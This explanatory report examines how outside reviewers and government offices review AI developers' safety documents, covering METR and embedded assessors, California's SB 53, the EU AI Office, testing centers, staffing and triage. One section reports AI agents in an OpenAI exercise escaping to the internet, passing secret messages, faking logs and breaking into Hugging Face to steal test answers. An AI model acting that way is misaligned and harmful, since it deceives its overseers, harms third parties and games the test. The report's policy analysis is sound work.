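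In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review for METR "relatively lightweight" because they worked from the internal report alone.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | Published documents | Could comment on a draft |
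| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal test data, written answers, one interview | Checked the text first, changed nothing |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one point |
| METR, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could veto or redact, did neither |
| METR, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact, removed most of the key evidence |

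The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could show readers everything they relied on, but they never saw the data that might have settled their doubts. METR saw far more in November but had to leave most of it out of its review. A redacted review is still more useful to the public than a developer's unchecked claim, if people have good reason to trust the reviewer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

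An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The evaluation group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders usually test only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company's staff may have been using it for months, and some dangers depend on how the company monitors that use. According to Apollo, testing the finished model would not have caught several recent incidents, because they arose earlier in development.

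Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that it had begun giving a METR team internal access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it can no longer veto publication.

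OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly how its access was limited, which is valuable because a finding of no problems means little unless readers know what the evaluators were allowed to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, a six-week review of the quality of the company's internal alignment tests.

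Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but considered the promise unmet.

Reviewers can accomplish far more per hour when they have access to a developer's internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. That is about 120 hours of work, a fifth of the time spent on DeepMind's safety case. The two projects had different goals, but the employee could not have found those vulnerabilities by reading a published document.

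The main worry about embedded assessors is that they may not be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close personal ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

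METR has clearly shown competence, one of the three qualities that effective challenge requires in a bank's reviewers. Its incentives are harder to judge, since it could lose the access its work depends on if it writes a harsh report. It has contradicted Anthropic in public, most clearly over the early warning threshold, but in that review and in those of October 2025 and March 2026 it agreed that the overall risk was low. Anthropic may simply have been right each time. A better test will come when METR concludes that a risk is unacceptable and Anthropic has to decide whether to delay a model.

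METR has the least influence of the three. Its questions have led Anthropic to correct reports, but METR can't order a test or stop a release. Even legal powers don't guarantee that evaluators will use their access well. The OCC had ten times as many examiners at JPMorgan Chase as METR had people on its team at Anthropic, and they still did not investigate the London Whale's trades in time.

### How many reviews the experts could do

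METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in roughly the year to November 2026, while also testing models and doing other research. Money is probably not its main constraint, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

The number of people qualified for this work is uncertain, but the twelve whom METR and Apollo assigned to Anthropic and OpenAI allow a rough estimate. At 1,600 working hours a year each, they have 19,200 hours in total. The review of DeepMind's case took 640 hours, so they could finish 30 reviews of that length a year if they did nothing else. There are certainly other qualified people in the rest of METR and Apollo, in universities and in government. But the 640 hours covered only one round of criticism, and a proper exchange with the developer would take longer.

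The amount of reviewer time needed depends on what the experts review. Anthropic published eight system cards in seven months of 2026. Ten developers at that pace would produce about 137 a year, and spending 640 hours on each card would take 55 full-time reviewers. The twelve experts could do 22 percent of that work. Software might save some of this time, for example by checking that every claim in a safety case comes with evidence.

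Another solution is to review companies instead of models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when the developers release models. Two 640-hour reviews a year for each of ten companies would need only eight full-time people. But a company could train and start using a much more capable model between reviews.

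Adding newcomers would increase capacity more slowly than these calculations suggest, because the experienced members of Barrett's team noticed the most faults and the others first had to learn the method. Embedding also concentrates the available experts' time on one company. Six people working full-time at Anthropic provide 9,600 hours a year, enough for 15 reviews like the one of DeepMind's case.

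## Government offices that receive AI safety documents

Few outsiders review AI safety documents, and those who do work at the developers' invitation. A government can require developers to file the documents and hire its own examiners. So far, the new AI laws specify in some detail what developers must file, but they seldom specify who must examine it.

### What California receives

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table is based on the text of the law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

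| Document | Due | Recipient | Official who must examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, covering ten topics such as risk thresholds and security | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days | The public | None named |
| Transparency report, which can be part of a system card | By the day of release | The public | None named |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | None named |
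| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Any appropriate authority, such as the police | None named |

A company writes the rules in its framework and must then follow them. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An official can therefore object that a framework omits a required topic or that the company broke its own rules, but not that the rules are weak.

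The Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, collects the confidential reports through its cybersecurity center. The agency's page for filers, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what to submit but not who will read it.

The summaries of internal use need an official reader more than any other document on the list. They cover models that a company's staff may be using long before the public hears of them, as happened with Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public, but legislators changed that to confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis. Bloggers and journalists therefore can't look for faults in them as they can with system cards, and if no one at the agency reads the summaries closely, probably no one outside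 the company will.

Reading the summaries would not take many people. If ten companies each filed four a year and an examiner spent 100 hours on each, the work would take 4,000 hours a year, or two and a half full-time employees. The agency's lack of powers is a bigger problem. SB 53 entitles it to a summary, but not to the full assessment, the model or interviews with the staff who ran the tests. It can't impose fines either. The law firm O'Melveny explains that the state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

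Nothing happens automatically if a summary goes unread, and the developer can go on using the model.

### An AI attack that fell below the threshold

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise when they exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. The agents left each other secret messages, faked parts of their activity logs and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

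At a hearing in the state Assembly on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or injury.
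- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

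Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the clause on deception could have applied. The faked logs look like deception of the developer, and a hacking exercise is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. Snow's conclusion is easier to defend if the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether it did is a matter of judgment, and the developer judges first because the state normally sees only the incidents that a company decides to report.

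A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm while considering the bill. A threshold that leaves out an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company is too high for a law meant to warn the state of emerging dangers, even though reports of minor break-ins could overwhelm a small office.

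The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had let in, who came from METR and the research group Redwood Research. The investigators studied 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation that is not bound by such an agreement, but it began only after the harm was public.

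Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized information about incident reports each year from January 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*. If the total is zero, readers won't know whether no reportable incidents occurred or companies failed to report them.

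### How much verification California wants

Critics of SB 53 complain that it has no systematic verification. An earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any.

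*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defended the law's approach. It argued that policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, whereas requiring companies to disclose what they know produces evidence for better rules later. The report advised California to decide carefully which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommended that the state build up its supply of evaluators and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

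Giving that advice means accepting much of the critics' case. The Carnegie group describes an approach in which government bodies have the power to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 provides little of that power beyond reviewing incident reports and suing over false statements. The disagreement is mostly about whether the state should have passed disclosure rules before it had a way to check the disclosures. The case for passing the rules first would be more convincing if the state were already using the first year's filings to decide what to check.

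Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the outcome. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 report that recommended "trust but verify" to California. One co-author now works at Anthropic, another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which should benefit from the expertise, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Newsom has moved closer to the bill he vetoed. In September 2026, after the reports of rogue AI agents, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations, which came out eight days after the Carnegie report. They would have the state, not the companies, set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout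 a model's training, development and use. Companies would report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The legislature has not yet enacted these proposals.

Newsom also signed two bills that could supply some of the testers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A California Assembly analysis of SB 813 noted that the state had not yet enacted an independent audit requirement and that this gap was growing more significant. Private auditors would save the state much staff time, but someone must still check their work, particularly if the developers choose and pay them, as Enron did with the auditor that approved its accounts.

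New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three states require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers.

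Similar laws save developers work because one framework can satisfy several states. The states could agree to divide the work of examining it, with one office checking security and another reviewing the tests for biological weapons risks. Without such an agreement, each office may assume that another has read the document closely.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Signatories give the Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The report describes the model, its risks and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, though the code allows a short delay for the full version. Developers must update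 the report when the risks change materially.

Under the code, a model report includes an argument as well as test results, so it is closer to a safety case than a typical system card is. But it isn't an application for approval, so a developer can start selling the model before the Office has read the report.

The Office's powers are much stronger than California's. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Under the AI Act, those measures can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation in California. Little is public about how the Commission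 has used these powers in their first months.

The Office's staff numbers may limit what it does with the documents it receives. In 2024 the Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff, and in 2025 it reported more than 125. These staff also promote AI research and the use of AI in industry, among other work, so many fewer are available to examine model reports.

The Commission also interprets the duty to report incidents more broadly than California does. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as "serious incidents". The code gives signatories five days to make a first report of such a breach. The attack on Hugging Face might well qualify, and OpenAI has signed the code. But the code is voluntary, and the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the law,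 which a developer could dispute in court. That reading still matters because only the Commission enforces these rules.

Martino Lena thinks that better access alone won't let the Office judge what it receives, because developers present choices about values as technical methods. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted a refusal in a test of dangerous abilities as a success, assuming the model could have done the task but would not. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70 percent if refusals count as successes and 40 percent if they count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but if another developer makes the opposite choice, an official comparing the two scores will learn very little about which model is more dangerous.

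Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to have developers record what they decided at each point and why. Officials could then compare companies and question the outliers, much as bank supervisors compare different banks' estimates for the same loans. The list would take little staff time to use, but it would add to the paperwork, and officials would still need other evidence to check whether a developer had followed its stated method.

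Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers, according to Martino Lena. These officials would have a legal mandate, which embedded assessors such as METR lack. If each team had six members, like METR's at Anthropic, covering ten developers would take 60 people, about half the AI Office's total staff in 2025. Most of the leading developers are American, so the plan would need their consent or the US government's.

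### The testing centers in Washington and London

The United States and Britain have each set up a center to test models directly, so their staff can check some of a developer's claims instead of just reading them. Both centers depend on developers' cooperation.

The American office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, until recently. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, described a center in poor shape. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in.

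The center has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If it still tests models, other offices that could use the results, such as California's, can't read them. Independent researchers can't check its methods either.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think the move could bring the center more attention and money. Banks' model reviewers need both independence and influence, and the center may be giving up some independence to gain influence. In September President Trump asked AI companies to practice "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has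 not explained how it will monitor them.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a much stronger position, with more than 100 technical staff by its own account. It tested Mythos 5 in time for the system card to include its findings. But Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes. No British law required the company to do so, and without access even a well-funded institute can't test a model before release. The House of Commons report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) discusses independent verification and the evidence that developers should supply before release.

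### When a missed deadline permits release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models be required to undergo federal testing before public release, once the American center has enough expertise and capacity. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the center's findings and its own response. Congress would set a deadline for the tests. If the center missed it "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

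There are good reasons to have a deadline. Without one, an understaffed office could hold up a useful product for months without facing any consequences. Developers would also have less reason to release improvements in small steps if each step meant an open-ended wait. Because the center could not block a release anyway, a missed deadline would deprive the public only of information.

But that information is the whole purpose of the test. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, made the main objection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the proposal. Khan pointed out that the rule would bind developers least when the center was most overloaded, since a shortage of testers would in effect permit release.

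The table illustrates this with invented figures. Developers submit 20 models a year, each test takes 1,000 hours, and each tester works 1,600 hours a year.

| Testers | Tests finished in a year | Models released without a finished test |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |

Congress could thus weaken the rule by cutting the center's budget, without repealing it. Even 13 testers would be enough only if the models arrived at a steady pace. The testers have about 1,730 hours a month in total, so if four models arrived together with a one-month deadline, they would finish one and the other three could go on sale untested. Such clusters are likely because AI developers often release models within weeks of their competitors.

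The rule also affects whether developers want the center to have enough staff. Drug companies have a reason to pay for more reviewers because a drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. An AI developer under OpenAI's rule would lose nothing from a shortage of testers and might get its product out with less scrutiny. OpenAI has asked for more money for the center, but a law should not depend on every developer doing so.

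OpenAI's condition that the center first have enough capacity would help at the start, but not if the center later lost staff, as the FDA and the SEC did in 2025. Khan suggested matching the center's funding to its workload, or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension would work well for a temporary rush, but if the center received 20 models a year and could test only 16, the backlog would grow by four a year until even the extensions weren't long enough.

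Anthropic has proposed a stricter system, modeled on aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. That would make the tests binding, but staff shortages and mistaken results would then do much more harm to developers and their customers.

### How many people the work would need

The best-known estimate of the staff a government would need is by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, which appeared in 2024. They studied nine systems of inspection and auditing, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each, they counted the public employees who worked on audits and scaled the number to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year:

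*Staff needed for AI = public audit staff in the other industry × ($25 billion ÷ that industry's revenue)*

For example, if 3,000 officials inspected an industry with $300 billion in revenue, the equivalent for AI, scaled by revenue, would be 250. Stein and colleagues also considered which industries AI most resembles. Governments tend to do more of the inspecting themselves where failures could be catastrophic, where tests are expensive and sensitive, and where a few companies dominate. If AI is such an industry, a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit it.

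Stein and colleagues called this a first, simplistic estimate. Revenue is a poor measure of the work, which depends more on how many new models there are and how hard they are to test. AI companies' revenue has grown so much since 2024 that the same formula would now give a far higher number, although Khan still counted only about five leading developers in 2026.

A different calculation gives a similar result. Stein and colleagues expected some tests to need up to 12 auditors per threat. Testing one model for four threats, such as hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself, could then occupy 48 people. If five developers had models ready in the same weeks, the center could need 240.

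CAISI has far fewer staff than that. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads (an invented but plausible figure), its $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Khan reported that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implied about $100 million a year, enough for 400 people on the same assumption. Britain's institute has 100 or more technical staff, which is at the lower end of the estimate for the much larger United States. The European AI Office has more than 100 employees, but only some of them examine models.

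The estimate also depends on how much of the work the government does itself. Stein and colleagues recommended that officials, or experts they appoint, run the tests that need deep access to a model or involve secrets such as weapons data. Private auditors could examine a company's management and run standard benchmarks under public supervision. Khan went further, arguing that because there are so few leading developers, the government might set up its own assessments faster than it could build and certify a private auditing industry.

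In either case, the government has to recruit people AI companies also want. Khan expected the need for expert staff and secure facilities for classified work to limit the American center more than ordinary computing costs would. OpenAI suggested faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary postings for industry researchers. Khan replied that faster hiring wouldn't close the pay gap, and that a center staffed by people from AI companies would need rules to stop them from testing their former employers' models.

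## Triage: choosing what to examine

An office with too few examiners to read every document has to triage. It must decide which documents, or which parts of them, its experts will examine. The best measurements of triage come from workplace inspections and tax audits, where agencies choose thousands of cases a year, sometimes by lottery.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces workplace safety rules. Together with state agencies, it is responsible for about 8 million workplaces but can visit fewer than 1 percent of them, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

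### Inspections chosen by lottery

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors mostly go where injuries are already common. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. Choosing workplaces by lottery avoids both problems.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 uninspected workplaces of similar size in the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make employers keep fuller safety logs, which can make injuries seem to rise. The inspected workplaces afterward had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower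 injury costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline seemed to last at least five years and that the study found no detectable harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to build their own comparison group. For this reason, a Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence as moderate.

The same three economists later studied a federal program that randomly selected workplaces for inspection from a known list. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year about their injuries, then listed the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found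 that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.4 over five years, or 9 percent. They estimated the benefit to society at about $125,000 per inspection, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, was more cautious. Its *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that inspected workplaces had only 4 percent fewer serious injuries under the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time. But within three years of the random draw, OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been selected, and the 4 percent figure does not adjust for this. The true effect is probably larger than 4 percent, though the 9 percent estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for the late inspections.

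### Where an inspection does the most good

Johnson and colleagues also estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's rule |
|---|---|
| Random draw from those with high injury rates two years earlier (OSHA's rule) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
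| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

Better targeting could have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers over a decade, according to the economists' own summary, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024).

Most of the gain came from looking at four years of injuries. Injury rates vary a lot from year to year, so a workplace with one freak accident could end up on OSHA's list even though an inspector would find little to fix. Some of the gain may also come from favoring large workplaces, which may take longer to inspect. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, whereas the models predicted the total number of injuries, which tends to be higher at large workplaces.

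Machine learning added little to the four-year rule. Conversable Economist concluded that regulators might prefer a simple rule they can explain.

The last rule in the table is the most relevant to AI documents. Inspecting a dangerous employer who ignores inspectors is a poor use of time, and so is examining a faulty system card if the developer has no reason to act on the findings. But OSHA could estimate who responds to inspections only because its lottery had left thousands of similar workplaces uninspected. The results are also simulated. In the most realistic test, Johnson and colleagues built their models on the lists from 2001 to 2006, applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010, and got similar results.

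### Random audits and the tax agency's risk score

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns under its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to build a score that ranks other returns by how much they seem to need an audit. If the IRS relied only on audits of suspicious returns, it would learn little about the returns it had wrongly trusted.

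Even in the random sample, auditors find only about half of the tax that individuals underreport. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that allowing for undetected errors raises the estimate from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. A score built from the auditors' results is likely to overlook the same things they do. The results also arrive late. The IRS published its estimates for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022.

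Random audits work best alongside targeted ones. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) found in a simulation that a model trained only on random audits selected less lucrative tax returns than one trained on both random and targeted audits. A random sample probably contains too few serious cases for a model to learn to recognize them.

The IRS has since added models that look for unusual combinations of entries on a return without relying on past audits. One lists the three issues on each return that most deserve attention, and the auditor can add or drop issues. This freed 14 employees from sorting returns by hand. But TIGTA, the tax agency's inspector general, found in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the IRS could not readily show that its new models worked better than the methods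 they replaced. TIGTA recommended using audit results to improve the models, for instance by tracking which suggested issues led to a tax change and which productive ones auditors had added themselves. The IRS had rejected similar advice about its older score in 2019, according to TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), but this time it agreed to follow the advice if it had the staff.

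GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part-time. According to FedScoop, officials also warned that fewer audits would mean less data for training the agency's AI models.

A risk score also depends on what the agency wants to find. In a pilot, another IRS model raised the tax assessed per hour of auditing, but it also raised the share of audits that found nothing. That trade is good for revenue but bad if the agency wants to leave honest taxpayers alone. Similarly, an AI office that judged examiners by the number of faults they found would get many reports of minor ones, such as mislabeled charts, when finding one serious fault in ten examinations could be worth far more.

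### What a risk ranking misses

A ranking built on past faults can't detect a new kind of fault. If a document with such a fault scores low, nobody examines it, so nobody finds the fault or uses it to improve the scoring.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* explains that when OSHA ranked firms by injury rate, it sent inspectors to many that had high rates but were following all the rules. The ranking missed firms that underreported injuries and firms whose hazards had not yet seriously hurt anyone. Ranking AI documents by past harm would miss hazards for the second reason, because the most serious harms they discuss have not happened and so have left no record.

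Companies can also game a ranking by changing what it measures. Johnson and colleagues looked for employers who reported injury rates just below OSHA's cutoffs and found no sign of them. But OSHA had made cheating difficult. Employers could hardly predict the cutoffs, which applied to injuries from two years earlier and usually changed every year. OSHA also checked a random sample of survey answers against employers' injury logs, and its inspection list included some employers who did not answer or who reported suspiciously few injuries. An AI office with a published scoring rule and five developers to oversee would be much easier to game.

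Random selection helps with both problems, because a company can't lower its chance of being selected and the results show how many faults the score has missed. Random audits also let outsiders test a ranking for bias. Researchers used them to study why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, and Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* describes the method.

It is less clear whether the chance of being drawn makes companies more careful. Workplaces just above OSHA's cutoff faced a much higher risk of inspection than those just below it, but the ones above it that OSHA did not visit were no safer. But OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so this is a weak test of an announced threat. TIGTA cites research finding that tax audits encouraged other taxpayers to comply.

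### Twelve documents and four examinations

Suppose an office receives twelve safety documents a year and has time to examine four fully. Three of the twelve contain a serious fault, and a full examination always finds it. (If examinations found only 80 percent of faults, the average number found under each method below would be a fifth lower.) Four documents chosen at random will include one faulty document on average (4 × 3 ÷ 12 = 1), but in about one year in four they will include none.

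The value of a risk score depends on its hit rate, *h*, the share of the documents it selects that turn out to be faulty. If the office examines the three highest-ranked documents and draws a fourth at random from the other nine, the random draw has a one-in-nine chance of finding each remaining fault:

*Faults caught by four ranked = 4h*

*Faults caught by three ranked and one random = 3h + (3 − 3h) ÷ 9*

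| Hit rate of the score | Four random | Four ranked | Three ranked, one random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

A score with a 25 percent hit rate is no better than chance. A rate of 10 percent is worse than chance, which could happen if careless developers had learned to write documents that score well. At 50 percent, the random draw makes the office miss an average of one more fault every three years. The real loss is probably smaller, because the formula assumes that the score's fourth choice is as likely to be faulty as its first. If a score put the three faulty documents in the top three places, replacing the fourth choice would not cause the office to miss any.

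If one of the three faults is of a new kind that the score always ranks last, the four examinations chosen by score will never find it. The random draw has an 11 percent chance of finding it each year, or about 45 percent over five years. Johnson and colleagues had more than 16,000 cases in their lottery, but an AI office that examined one random document a year would need decades to learn how good its score was.

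An office with so little data must rely on judgment or on simple rules that don't require a record of past faults. It could borrow the idea of a holding tank for drugs approved in a rush, and reread documents it first read in a month when several developers released models at once.

### Completeness, changes and summaries

Screening for completeness is the form of triage that takes the least work. The FDA turns away drug applications with missing parts before its specialists review them, and the STREAM standard could serve as a similar checklist for tests of biological and chemical risks. A clerk or a language model could do the first pass. But a complete document can still be false, and a checklist doesn't help with a danger that its writers did not think of. Screening is therefore more useful for finding documents to send back for repair than for finding the dangerous ones.

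Another shortcut, which some reviewers of system cards now use, is to read only what has changed since the last version. This can miss passages that should have been updated. Suppose a developer argues that its staff would notice a model misbehaving, then copies the argument into the next card, though the new model works ten times as fast and staff read a much smaller share of its output. A comparison of the two cards would not flag that argument. One remedy is to also reread a different fifth of the unchanged text with each new card. At the rate Anthropic published cards in 2026, an examiner would get through all of it in less than five months.

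Documents can also come in tiers, with a short summary that leads to fuller chapters and then to the evidence. In Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report on California's law, the introduction gives the main argument of each later chapter, and only officials who face a particular decision need the rest. Tiers save a lot of time, but they let the document's author choose what to emphasize. The summary of the Fable 5 card, for example, omitted the UK institute's finding that the model was more likely to compromise safety research. An examiner can guard against this by first reading a few chapters that the summary hardly mentions. California can't do this because it receives only summaries of developers' internal risk assessments.

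### Choosing documents or choosing claims

The IRS can leave most tax returns unaudited because each one puts only a limited sum at risk. An AI office that left eight of twelve documents unopened might miss the one about a model capable of mass harm. Reading all twelve would take only about 60 hours, so the office can read them all and decide whether to check a few documents in full or selected claims in each.

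In the example, examiners could use the time for four full examinations to check a third of each of the twelve documents instead. If they chose that third at random, they would catch one fault a year on average, the same as if they fully examined four random documents. If they picked the right third 60 percent of the time (an invented figure), they would catch 1.8. The better method therefore depends on whether examiners are better at picking documents or parts of documents, assuming they can find a fault by checking only the part that contains it.

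Overseers would probably be better at guessing which claims are weak than which documents are. An office overseeing a handful of developers has few past faults from which to predict the next bad document, but an expert who reads a safety argument can often tell where it is weak. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case noticed many of its problems on the first reading. Checking some claims from every developer also means that none goes a year without scrutiny. METR already works this way in some of its reviews, which cover a single section of an Anthropic risk report.

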